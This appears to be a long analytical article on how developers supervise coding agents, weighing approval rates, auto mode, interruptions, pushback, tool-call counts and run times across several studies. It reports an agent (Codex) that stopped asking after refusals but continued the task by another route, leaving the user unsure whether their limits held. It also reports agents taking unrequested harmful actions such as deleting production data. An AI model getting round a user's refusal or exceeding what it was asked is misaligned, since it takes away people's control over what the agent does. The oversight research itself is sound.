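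The 13.6% is therefore not a general measure of how well people review an agent's actions. People refuse much more often when bad actions are common and easy to understand, and when the session is short. Developers who use coding agents rarely work under those conditions.

Yan's other two groups saw fewer prompts but were no stricter. For 44 participants, a model reviewed each action first and sent them only the 10 it didn't approve, which included all seven overreach actions. These participants approved 46% of the seven, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Another 35 participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the requests came, they approved 67% of the overreach actions.

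So cutting the number of prompts, the usual remedy for fatigue, may not restore attention by itself. But the last group's 67% is hard to compare with the other groups' results. Participants who had chosen "never" for a category didn't get those prompts, so the answers came disproportionately from people less worried about that kind of action. Yan also added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, to bring it closer in size to the others.

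### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. Its researchers took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, using only data from account holders who had agreed to its analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured how severe any harm was. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that the researchers could set aside harm the user had requested.

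Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval also had a higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions and 12 in each involved serious unintended harm. If the systems flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although neither mode was safer. The systems could easily flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, for instance if those sessions contain more actions. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the numbers of flagged and unflagged sessions in each mode.

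People also chose their own mode in those months, some of them to suit the task. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure, so his riskiest sessions end up in the manual group. If many developers do the same, manual approval will look dangerous because people use it for risky work.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, commissioned the tester experiment, did the session comparison itself, and published both to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The experiment is the stronger evidence because each dangerous command went to both a tester and the classifier, so differences between tasks can't explain the result. The gap of 75 percentage points is also hard to attribute to an artificial setting. The experiment supports the claim that people who click through many prompts catch few dangerous commands, but it doesn't show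 how auto mode compares with an engineer carefully reviewing changes to a system they are responsible for.

### How developers say they handle prompts

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and many probably do all three depending on the request. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they hadn't expected.

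A developer who works this way might approve fifty test runs without reading them and then stop at a deletion. That developer would be supervising quite well despite a 98% approval rate. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous. Either the testers had less reason to care, or people are worse than they believe at noticing the one request that matters. Self-reports can't settle this, because someone who approved a dangerous command without reading it wouldn't know they had.

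About a third of the respondents admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". Another had three hours to deliver something, read none of the code, and shipped it once it worked. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. This is a problem for any tool that turns repeated approvals into a saved rule, as Claude Code offers to do.

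Even refusing an agent's request may not achieve what the user wanted. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped asking but continued the task another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Counting refusals would make each of these look like successful supervision.

Most of the supervision that developers described takes place outside permission prompts. In the same survey, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, 52% checked the result at the end, and about half set limits before the agent started. Forty percent said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, likewise found that oversight starts with configuration and planning and continues through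 later checks of the work. A developer who writes a deny rule before the run and reviews the finished code has supervised the agent, even if they approved nothing in between.

### Interruptions and corrections

Interruptions are the easiest sign of supervision to count. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. More experienced users also use full auto-approve more often. Anthropic's researchers inferred that supervision shifts with experience from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

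Many interruptions have little to do with safety. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Another 14% came from users who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, and 5% came from users who had changed their minds about what they wanted. Anthropic doesn't list preventing a dangerous action among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented one.

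*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check, based on sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Claude Code users in these sessions interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Far more often, they waited for the turn to end and then objected. These objections, which Baumann and colleagues call pushback, followed about 46% of prompts and included correcting the agent, rejecting its work and reporting that something was broken.

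| Form of supervision | When it happens | What it can prevent | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing a permission prompt | Before an action | That action | 3% to 7% of prompts (Anthropic) |
| Interrupting | During a turn | Whatever the agent would have done next | 5% to 9% of turns (Anthropic); 3.5% to 5.2% (Baumann and colleagues) |
| Pushback | After a turn | Keeping or building on bad work | About 46% of prompts (Baumann and colleagues) |

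Frequent pushback shows that people are paying attention to the results, but it does not replace a check before a dangerous action. Pushback works well for faulty code, which the agent can rewrite, but comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database or published a password.

The 46% is also approximate. A small language model classified the messages, and in a test it agreed with human annotators on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases. The collection leaves out sessions whose work the user abandoned without saving it to the project, and those may contain the most pushback. About 16% of its sessions come from the project that makes the logging tool.

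The rates of interruption and pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, while auto mode went from a preview to the default on many plans. The rates were also similar whether people wrote some of the code in a session or the agent wrote virtually all of it. At least among these developers, handing over more of the work doesn't seem to have stopped people from objecting to the result.

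A user can object to an agent's work without checking it well. For example, a user can report that a page fails to load without reading any code, but may not notice when a page loads and charges the wrong amount. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied silent defects like this, including faulty refund logic. Some participants ran a check that exposed the defect and still failed to recognise it. They did better in a second round, apparently by aiming their checks better and understanding the results rather than by checking more often, so a count of checks would not have shown the improvement.

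Anthropic reports that among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. "Intervention" presumably covers more than interruption, because a user who interrupts 9% of turns would need a 60-turn session to interrupt 5.4 times.

Anthropic's researchers see the drop in interventions as a sign that the agent needed less help, and the higher success rate supports that reading. But the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention count is an average over all sessions. Shorter sessions would also lower the count. If the average session shrank from 54 turns to 33 and people still intervened in one turn out of ten, the average would fall from 5.4 interventions to 3.3 without any change in how closely they supervised.

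### Questions from the agent

An agent can also involve a person by asking questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. When Claude stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request and 11% were to get confirmation before acting. The researchers add that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

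Baumann and colleagues found nearly the reverse. In their data, Claude Code stopped to ask in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted, and the difference from Anthropic's result surprised them. The two studies may not count the same events. Baumann and colleagues' example of an agent's question is a call to a tool that shows the user a list of options. If they counted only those calls, they would have missed questions that Claude wrote as ordinary text at the end of a turn. Anthropic had Claude read the sessions and judge why work stopped, which would pick up both kinds.

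The kind of work also affects how often agents ask questions. Baumann and colleagues report that agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or tests. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that harder requests produce more questions. Users who mostly ask the agent to explain code would see few questions for that reason alone.

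Many developers would like agents to stop at particular points. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% wanted the agent to stop and ask when its instructions were unclear, and 65% wanted to hear from it before it touched production code or anything else critical or security-sensitive. Respondents tended to want check-ins for the problems that had made them intervene before. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a system that adjusts how much freedom a coding agent has, reports a much smaller survey of 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

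Users in SWE-chat already behave as if the agent's finished plan were such a milestone. Presenting the plan accounts for only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Some of these interruptions may be what Anthropic counts as rejected plans. Either way, these users step in just before the agent starts to change files, when it is easiest to redirect.

Auto mode, which encourages the model to keep working, removes some of the pauses that developers say they want. If the model asks fewer questions after August 2026, the cause could be auto mode rather than a better understanding of its users.

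### Active monitoring or harder tasks

Anthropic bases its claim that people continue to supervise after they stop approving actions mainly on a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns. It acknowledges that the rise may instead reflect experienced users attempting harder tasks that need more human input. Its data make this plausible, because users interrupt more often as tasks become more complex. Someone who moved from fixing typos to redesigning a payment system would interrupt more without watching more closely.

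Longer turns could have the same effect. A turn with twenty actions gives the user more to object to than a turn with five. If experienced users' turns contain more than 1.8 times as many actions as beginners' turns, experienced users interrupt less per action than beginners do.

Some users do differ by that much. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that an expert's prompt typically led to 12 actions and a novice's to five, a ratio of 2.4. Claude rated users' knowledge of the task at hand, so an expert may be new to Claude Code. If long-standing users even partly resemble experts, longer turns could explain much of the rise in interruptions.

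In the same study, the gap between experts and novices appears within every kind of work and at every level of task value, so a different mix of tasks can't explain all of it. But when Anthropic held the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the month and the model family constant, each step up the five-point expertise scale added only about 9% more actions, or about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert. The raw difference was 140%, so the work people bring to the agent seems to account for a good part of how much it does per prompt.

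Beginners also have a mechanical reason to interrupt less. In Manual mode, a user who dislikes the next command can refuse it at the prompt. A user with auto-approve has to press Escape, and only Escape counts as an interruption. Some of the increase with experience may therefore be the same objections made in a different way. Anthropic could check this by adding refused prompts to interruptions and comparing the total for new and experienced users.

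Active monitoring probably explains part of the rise in interruptions. A third of interruptions supply context or corrections, which users can usually do only if they have followed the agent's work. Most of the developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed also said they stepped in when necessary. But the increase is small enough that harder tasks, longer turns and missing prompts could together account for all of it. Anthropic could help separate these explanations by comparing new and experienced users on tasks of similar complexity and counting interruptions per action.

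Interruption rates, like approval rates, can't distinguish a user who watched and found nothing wrong from one who wasn't watching. This ambiguity affects the 91% of turns that experienced users don't interrupt. The tester experiment avoided this problem for permission prompts by planting commands that a careful person should refuse. A similar experiment for auto-approved sessions would plant a mistake in the agent's work and record whether the user stopped the agent in time.

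## Counting tool calls between human turns

The log of an agent session also shows how many tool calls follow each human message. This is the simplest measure of run length, and it doesn't depend on the speed of the model or the computer. A slow test suite, for example, makes a turn last longer but adds no calls. Published figures range from 2 to 21 calls, partly because researchers have summarised the count in different ways.

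### Several counts from one session

Suppose that the developer with the online shop comes back to add gift cards and sends the agent five prompts:

| What the developer asks for | Tool calls |
| --- | --- |
| An explanation of how the checkout adds up the total | 4 |
| Gift cards at the checkout | 21 |
| A new label on the button | 2 |
| A fix for an error with expired cards | 20 |
| The change sent to the team | 3 |

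The agent made 50 calls, so the mean is 10 per prompt. The median is 4, and the longest chain is 21.

The mean helps estimate how much work agents do in total, and the median shows what usually happens after a message. The longest chain is a closer measure of how far the agent can get alone, but it is little help in describing the other turns. If the developer had sent ten more prompts that each led to one call, the mean would have dropped to 4 and the median to 1, while the longest chain would still be 21.

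The average number of calls per prompt across sessions depends on how the sessions are combined. Suppose one session has five prompts and 50 calls, and a second has one prompt and 30 calls. Dividing the 80 calls by the six prompts gives about 13. Averaging the two sessions' means, 10 and 30, gives 20, because the second session's single prompt has as much weight as the other five together.

Calls per user prompt can also overstate how many calls an agent makes without human input, because a permission prompt doesn't end a turn. In the earlier session about discount codes, the first turn contained five calls, but the developer approved three of them by hand. The agent never made more than two calls in a row without input from the developer.

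### Longer chains among Anthropic's staff

In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from its own employees, from February and August 2025. Between those months, the longest run of consecutive tool calls in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

The article's summary says, more loosely, that Claude Code used to complete about 10 actions before needing human input and now "generally" handles around 20. But an average of maximums doesn't describe what generally happens. The agent in the gift-card session reached 21 calls once, but made four or fewer after three of the five prompts.

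The average number of calls per turn may have risen much less than the maximum. Within a session, the average lies between the longest chain divided by the number of turns and the longest chain itself. For a session with Anthropic's average figures, that is about 1.6 to 9.8 calls per turn in February and 5.2 to 21.2 in August. These ranges overlap, so the average could have stayed the same, although a rise is much more likely.

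Anthropic concluded that employees were delegating more and that Claude needed less oversight. The mix of work also changed, with new features rising from 14% to 37% of usage and design and planning from 1% to 10%. Building a feature usually takes more steps than explaining an error message, so some of the longer chains of tool calls probably came from different requests rather than from employees being more willing to let the agent continue.

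Human turns may also have dropped because people spread their work across sessions. Some employees said they constantly had several copies of Claude running, and a person who splits a job across three sessions will have fewer turns in each, even if they type just as much in total. Long chains of tool calls also didn't mean that people had stopped checking the work. More than half of the engineers and researchers the company surveyed said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude.

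These figures can't be combined with Anthropic's later series on human interventions per session among its staff. That series starts at 5.4 interventions in August 2025, when the transcripts averaged only 4.1 human turns, so the two must differ in what they count or which sessions they include.

### Anthropic's customers

For customers, the main source is Anthropic's expertise study, which covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Anthropic reports that each prompt led to around 10 actions on average and about 2,400 words of output.

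The researchers also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to Claude or the user. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). In sessions where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per turn. In sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16.

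Agents do more per prompt when people leave more of the decisions to them, but this doesn't show that handing over decisions causes longer runs, because those people may also be asking for more work. Someone who types "build me a booking page" leaves most of the planning to Claude and also asks for much more work than someone who wants a function renamed.

Claude took five actions and produced about 600 words per prompt for novices, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. Counting actions understates the gap in output because Claude also produced more text per action for experts, roughly 270 words compared with 120 for novices.

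Some of that gap may come from how people divide up their requests. The expertise ratings were based partly on how precisely users framed their directions. For example, two people might want the same booking page. One puts the layout, the payment rules and the tests into a single message, and the agent makes 12 calls. The other spreads them over three messages, and the agent makes four calls after each. The agent does the same work for both, but the first person gets three times as many actions per prompt and is likely to look more expert.

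A small share of sessions have far longer chains:

| Average actions per prompt in the session | Share of sessions |
| --- | --- |
| More than 100 | About 2% |
| More than 200 | About 1 in 270 |
| More than 500 | About 1 in 2,300 |

These sessions raise the mean substantially. If the figure of 10 is an ordinary average across sessions, the top 2% contribute at least 2.5 of those 10 actions, even if every session is at the bottom of its band. The other 98% would then average fewer than eight actions.

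But the overall figure may be a geometric mean, which very large values raise less than they raise an ordinary average. Anthropic's chart of the expertise results shows geometric means. For the gift-card session, for instance, the geometric mean is 6.3 and the ordinary average is 10. If the overall figure is also a geometric mean, the ordinary average is higher than 10.

The study excludes scripted runs and use through other companies' code editors. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Including it might well raise the number of tool calls per human message, since nobody takes part after the run starts.

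### Why 21.2 and 10 don't show a fall

Anthropic's headline figures of about 10 actions in February 2025 and about 20 in August 2025 are averages of the longest chain in each transcript, while its figure of about 10 for the following months is an average over prompts. Because the measures differ, the drop from 20 to 10 doesn't show that agents lost independence. The gift-card session, for example, has a longest chain of 21 and a mean of 10.

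The earlier study covered Anthropic's employees, who build the model and had early access to new tools, while the later one covers customers in many occupations, including people with no coding background. So the difference between the two groups wouldn't be a trend even if Anthropic had used the same statistic for both.

The article on the expertise study gives a single figure for actions per prompt over the whole seven months, so it doesn't show whether the number changed. During that time, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. Larger tasks would plausibly need more actions. Anthropic could check for a trend, because it held the month constant when it compared novices with experts and so must have the actions for each month.

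### Most prompts lead to only a few calls

The clearest evidence of the gap between the mean and the median comes from a small dataset outside Anthropic. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from the everyday work of 43 developers, including themselves, who used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The median was 2 tool calls per request, while the mean was 10.8, close to Anthropic's figure for customers.

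At least a quarter of requests led to no tool calls, while one in ten led to 30 or more and one in a hundred led to 113 or more. The average of about 11 calls per request is correct for these developers, but few of their requests led to close to 11 calls.

Half of the sessions contained only one request, and the median session had 25 tool calls. But some sessions had more than a hundred requests, many of them presumably short, and these long sessions supplied a large share of all requests. If Zhu and colleagues had averaged each session first and then averaged the results, they would probably have got much more than 10.8.

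*CacheWise* (2026), a study of Claude Code users working on open-source projects, reports that requests to the model following a completed tool call were 20 times as frequent at the median as requests from the user. In the TraceLab data, the median session had 15 requests following a tool call and one from the user. The two results are fairly close if the CacheWise median is also taken over sessions.

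The choice of agent seems to matter too. In the TraceLab data, Claude Code averaged about 7 tool calls for each user message that started it working, and Codex averaged about 16. This doesn't show that people gave Codex twice as much freedom, because only some of the developers used both products, and they may have used them for different work. Also, one of the three tools Codex used most sends input to a command that is already running, so a single long command can account for several calls.

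### Copilot at production scale

The largest published count covers GitHub Copilot. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied records from 3.2 million users in the United States during the first week of June 2026. The records include 13.5 million sessions, 95.1 million turns and 774.7 million tool calls, but not prompts or code. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

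The paper's summary table lists a mean of 7.6 tool calls per turn, a median of 4 and a 90th percentile of 21, but the text gives the median as 3. The table also lists a 75th percentile of 7.9, which can't be a count for one turn because it isn't a whole number. The table therefore probably shows averages for each session, and 3 may be the median for individual turns. Dividing the total calls by the total turns gives 8.1, so the mean is about 8 either way.

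These traces come from Copilot in the editors VS Code and Visual Studio. GitHub also offers a cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers after a developer assigns it a task. The developer steps in by tagging Copilot in a comment, and each tagged comment starts a new session, according to *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026). A cloud agent session is therefore closer to a turn in the editor than to a session in the editor, so its calls per session shouldn't be compared with those in Liu and colleagues' data.

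The overall median hides large differences between users, whom Liu and colleagues sorted into five groups:

| Group | Share of users | Median tool calls per turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readers, who mostly have the agent read and search code | 41.7% | 4.8 |
| Coders, who mix reading, editing and running code | 30.4% | 6.2 |
| Terminal users, who mostly have it run commands | 11.0% | 4.0 |
| Deep-loop users, who start long chains of work | 9.2% | 20.0 |
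| Chat-only users | 7.6% | 0 |

The deep-loop users had 20 calls between human turns despite using agents less than coders did. The median deep-loop user had two sessions and six turns in the week, while the median coder had five sessions and 50 turns.

Deep-loop users were also relatively more active at weekends. Weekend sessions were fewer but averaged about a fifth more tool calls. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may take on more ambitious work when nobody interrupts them. A company that sampled only weekdays would get a slightly lower average count from the same users.

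### Retries, bundled commands and subagents

A long chain of tool calls can mean that an agent is stuck. Liu and colleagues found that about 9% of Copilot turns were loops in which tools kept failing and the agent kept retrying. The median such turn had 34 rounds of tool use. At 34 rounds each, these turns would account for roughly three of the seven or eight calls in the average turn. In one example, the agent made 35 tool calls as it repeatedly built the program, read the errors and changed the code.

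These retries can be useful, since the agent can learn from a failed build what to fix. But a model that got the code right the first time would make far fewer calls, and its shorter chains would make it look less independent. Most of the other calls are small steps. Reading a file accounts for 35% of all Copilot tool calls, so an agent can make 20 calls before it has changed anything.

Bundling several actions into one tool call lowers the count without changing the work. In the discount-code session, the agent saved the change and pushed it to the team's repository with one terminal command. If it had used two commands, the session would have had ten tool calls instead of nine. An agent can also write a short script that edits 200 files, and running it counts as one call. Copilot has a tool that makes several text replacements in one call.

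Bundling may become more common for reasons unrelated to autonomy. Each switch between the model and a tool adds delay and cost, and Zhu and colleagues recommend combining calls to reduce both. If the makers of coding agents do this, calls per prompt could fall while agents do more work.

An agent can also request several calls at once. Reading three files this way adds three to the count, although the model responded only once. This is fairly rare in Copilot, where 93% of batches contain a single call, but the largest batch had 108. Counting the model's responses instead of its tool calls avoids the problem and gives an average of 6.6 per turn for Copilot and 8.8 per request in the TraceLab data, a little below the tool-call averages.

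Subagents can change the count much more. Suppose the main agent in the gift-card session had launched a subagent to search the project for every place where the shop calculates a price, and the subagent had made 40 calls before reporting back. The main agent's log would show one call, while a log that included the subagent would show 41. Both counts are correct, but the first measures how many steps the main agent took and the second measures how much activity followed the developer's message.

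### The SWE-chat releases

SWE-chat, the collection of shared sessions that also supplied the interruption and pushback rates, shows how such details can produce an apparent trend. The developers in it installed a free tool from the company Entire that records agent sessions and stores them alongside the code. Baumann and colleagues collect the sessions from public GitHub repositories, so the dataset contains no private company code. It also over-represents people who try new tools early.

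The first release, in April 2026, contained about 355,000 tool calls and 63,000 prompts, or 5.6 calls per prompt. The September release contained about 2 million calls and 229,000 prompts, or 8.7 calls per prompt. If the later release only added sessions to the earlier one, the new sessions averaged about 9.9 calls per prompt, about 1.8 times the average for the old ones.

But the counting method changed between the releases. The September data include subagents' own transcripts for the agents that support this, and 48% of the Claude Code sessions use a subagent. If subagents made a little over a third of the calls in the September release, and the April release included none of their calls, the new records would account for the whole increase. That share is high but possible, since a single subagent can make many calls.

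The mix of products and projects also changed. Claude Code's share of the data fell from about 85% to 69%, and the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707. The difference between Claude Code and Codex in the TraceLab data suggests that a change in the product mix can shift the average even if people use each product the same way.

Even the April figure is uncertain. The paper's breakdown of tool calls by type adds up to about 308,000, not 355,000, which would give 4.9 calls per prompt. Baumann and colleagues removed data that seemed to come from bots before their analysis, which may explain the difference, although this would also have removed some prompts. The list of prompts also seems to include interruption notices and messages inserted by software, since the researchers filtered these out before sorting the prompts by topic. If so, the number of calls per message typed by a person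 would be somewhat higher in both releases.

The published figures for calls per prompt are closer to each other than the headlines suggest:

| Source | Sessions | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Code customers, October 2025 to April 2026 | About 10 (type of average unclear) | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | 43 developers, Claude Code and Codex, September 2025 to June 2026 | 10.8 | 2 |
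| Liu and colleagues | Copilot in two editors, one week in June 2026 | 7.6 or 8.1 | 3 or 4 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Shared open-source sessions, April 2026 release | 5.6 | – |
| Baumann and colleagues | Shared open-source sessions, September 2026 release | 8.7 | – |

The means all lie between about 5 and 11, and both available medians are 4 or lower. This spread is small enough that differences in products, users and counting rules could explain it. The table can't show whether the count rose between late 2025 and autumn 2026, because no source in it applied the same rules to comparable sessions at two dates.

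SWE-chat is the best place to look for a trend, because its data are public. Researchers could take only the Claude Code sessions, remove the subagents' calls and the automatic messages, and calculate the monthly mean and median from January to September. They would need to mark 14 August, when auto mode began rolling out as the default. Anyone whose logs include the permission mode could also compare Manual and auto mode sessions to see how much of any increase came from the change of setting.

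## Timing how long agents run between human inputs

Researchers time agents to measure how long people leave them alone, because counting tool calls doesn't show this. Twenty calls can take a minute, or three hours if each one starts a slow test. The reported times range from 20 seconds for a typical turn to 71 hours of agent work in a day, mostly because researchers timed different things.

### Starting and stopping the clock

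Anthropic's autonomy study timed whole turns, from when Claude started working to when it stopped. SyFI, a University of Washington project that publishes records of Claude Code and Codex sessions, describes a procedure that anyone with session logs can follow:

1. Find the user message that set the agent working. If several come before the model's first output, take the latest, so that an old message in a resumed session doesn't start the clock too early.
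2. Find the model's last output before the next user message that starts new work.
3. Subtract the first time from the second.

The measured run time includes time spent on tool calls but not the time the user took to reply. It also includes any time the agent spent waiting for permission, because that wait falls between two of the model's outputs.

Gaps like these can change the measured run length a lot. Suppose the developer with the online shop asks for a page that shows which items are in stock. The agent works for 3 minutes and then asks for permission to run a command, but the developer is away and takes 12 minutes to approve it. The agent works for another 2 minutes, waits 40 minutes while the shop's software rebuilds, and finishes 3 minutes later.

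| Rule | Length of the turn |
| --- | --- |
| Count everything from the request to the final answer | 60 minutes |
| Leave out the wait for permission | 48 minutes |
| Leave out any gap longer than 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Count only the time when the model is working | 8 minutes |

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's usage data for Codex, applies the 30-minute rule. It excludes longer gaps because they often mean that the agent is paused or waiting for the user. In the invented turn, though, the rule counts the coffee break and excludes the build. If the agent had checked on the build every ten minutes, no gap would have reached 30 minutes and the whole hour would have counted.

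Anthropic's article doesn't say whether its turn times include waits for users to answer permission prompts. New users started in Manual mode at the time, so some of the longest turns could include time when the user was away.

Besides the median, researchers often report the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. With about four turns in a typical Claude Code session, a turn that long would occur about once in 250 sessions. A published figure needs a list of excluded runs, which usually include all those that a script started.

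### A typical turn lasts under a minute

The median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds in Anthropic's February 2026 study and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the previous few months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. Anthropic's researchers had expected this stability in a fast-growing product, because new users give the agent less freedom.

Baumann and colleagues found that the median Claude Code turn in SWE-chat lasted about 20 seconds, and nine out of ten turns took less than a minute and a half. If the prompts include messages inserted by software, and each one started a new turn, those messages would lower the median.

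In the Claude Code records that jellyfishresearch collected from companies in spring 2026, the median turn was recorded as one minute. The formula counts in whole minutes and adds one to every turn, so one minute is the shortest duration it can produce. The actual median could be 20 seconds or 45 seconds.

Many turns are short because the user asked for very little. Johnston and colleagues report that in the week before 11 June 2026, about 40% of Codex turns used no external tool, meaning the agent only answered, as a chatbot would.

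### The longest turns in Claude Code

The 99.9th percentile changed much more than the median, rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 by early January 2026. It declined somewhat from mid-January, and Anthropic's article gives about 42 minutes when it compares the figure with other research. All of these are seven-day averages for interactive sessions.

Latent Space, an AI newsletter, read Anthropic's chart as showing a rebound after the model Opus 4.6 came out. Anthropic doesn't mention a rebound, and the study appeared on 18 February, so any rebound would be based on very little data. Searches in December 2026 found no later figures in the series.

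Anthropic suggests two reasons for the decline. One is the doubling of Claude Code's user base in early 2026. In this invented example, growth alone lowers the 99.9th percentile, just as it can lower an average auto-approval rate:

| | Turns per week | Over 45 minutes | Over 60 minutes | 99.9th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established users | 1,000,000 | 2,000 (0.2%) | 1,000 (0.1%) | 60 minutes |
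| Newcomers | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | Under 45 minutes |
| Everyone | 2,000,000 | 2,000 (0.1%) | 1,000 (0.05%) | 45 minutes |

Before the newcomers arrive, 0.2% of turns last more than 45 minutes. After they arrive, 0.1% do, and the 99.9th percentile drops from 60 minutes to 45, even though the established users run the same long turns as before.

New Claude Code users presumably start a few long turns, so the effect would have been weaker than in the example, but the actual decline was also much smaller. If new users were also diluting the figure as it rose in the months before January, established users' longest turns may have grown more than the chart shows.

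The other proposed reason is that people worked on hobby projects over the holidays, then went back to narrower tasks at work. If so, the holidays also helped produce the peak in early January, and the near-doubling since September overstates the lasting change. Anthropic could separate these effects by following only people who already used Claude Code in September and comparing the same weeks a year later.

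Anthropic also points out that the rise was smooth, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump at each release. But a seven-day average would blur a jump, and so would users switching to the new model at different times. When jellyfishresearch separated turns by model, it did find a jump. The 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after people began using it, then settled near 90 by late April. Opus 4.6 had held between about 70 and 100 minutes, so most of the jump was temporary. People may have tried the new model on unusually large tasks.

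### The longest turns in other data

| Source | Median | Between the 90th and 99th percentiles | 99.9th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September 2025 to February 2026 | About 45 seconds | – | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45, then about 42 |
| Baumann and colleagues, January to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 90th: under 1.5 minutes | 55 minutes |
| jellyfishresearch, spring 2026 | 1 minute (the lowest possible value) | 95th: 8 minutes; 99th: 27 minutes | 94 minutes |

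The three sources cover different people and measure time differently, so the change from 25 minutes to 94 in the last column can't be read as a steady rise.

The 55 minutes from SWE-chat is a single figure for the whole period. Baumann and colleagues write that agents are working autonomously for longer, but they also report that the longest turns fluctuated over those months, and they don't give values for the start and end. Their data may include too few turns above the 99.9th percentile to show a trend. If Claude Code's share of prompts is about the same as its share of sessions, the dataset has roughly 158,000 Claude Code turns, with about 158 above that percentile. That is four or five a week, so one developer who often starts long jobs could noticeably change the weekly figure.

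The 94 minutes from jellyfishresearch includes idle gaps. In a small sample of the longest turns, one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests and deployment to finish. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes, and jellyfishresearch described it as more like a "bot" than an agent. The records also have no direct marker for whether a person or a script started the run, so the turns the article calls interactive may include some scripted runs.

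Turns above the 99.9th percentile in length averaged 0.4 commits (saved sets of code changes), about 20 times as many as turns below the 90th percentile. But the longer turns lasted at least 94 minutes, while at least half of all turns took a minute or less, so these probably produced fewer commits per minute.

jellyfishresearch also reports that supervision was low in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. It defines supervision as the share of the turn's time in which the person is actively involved, and that share shrinks automatically as turns get longer. Two minutes of typing is half of a four-minute turn but only 2% of a 100-minute one. The measure also misses someone who watches the screen without typing.

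### Hours of agent work in a day

The largest figures come from Codex, where Johnston and colleagues added up all the agent time each person started in a day. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of turns. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day. OpenAI's summary of the research, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), gives the 99th-percentile figure as more than 60 hours, spread over several agents running in parallel.

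A day has only 24 hours, so these totals obviously can't be the length of one run. The 2.5 hours is easier to misread. All three of these invented employees have the same total:

| Employee's day | Total agent time | Longest run without human input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 turns of 45 seconds, one after another | 2.5 hours | 45 seconds |
| One turn of 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Five agents at the same time, 30 minutes each | 2.5 hours | 30 minutes |

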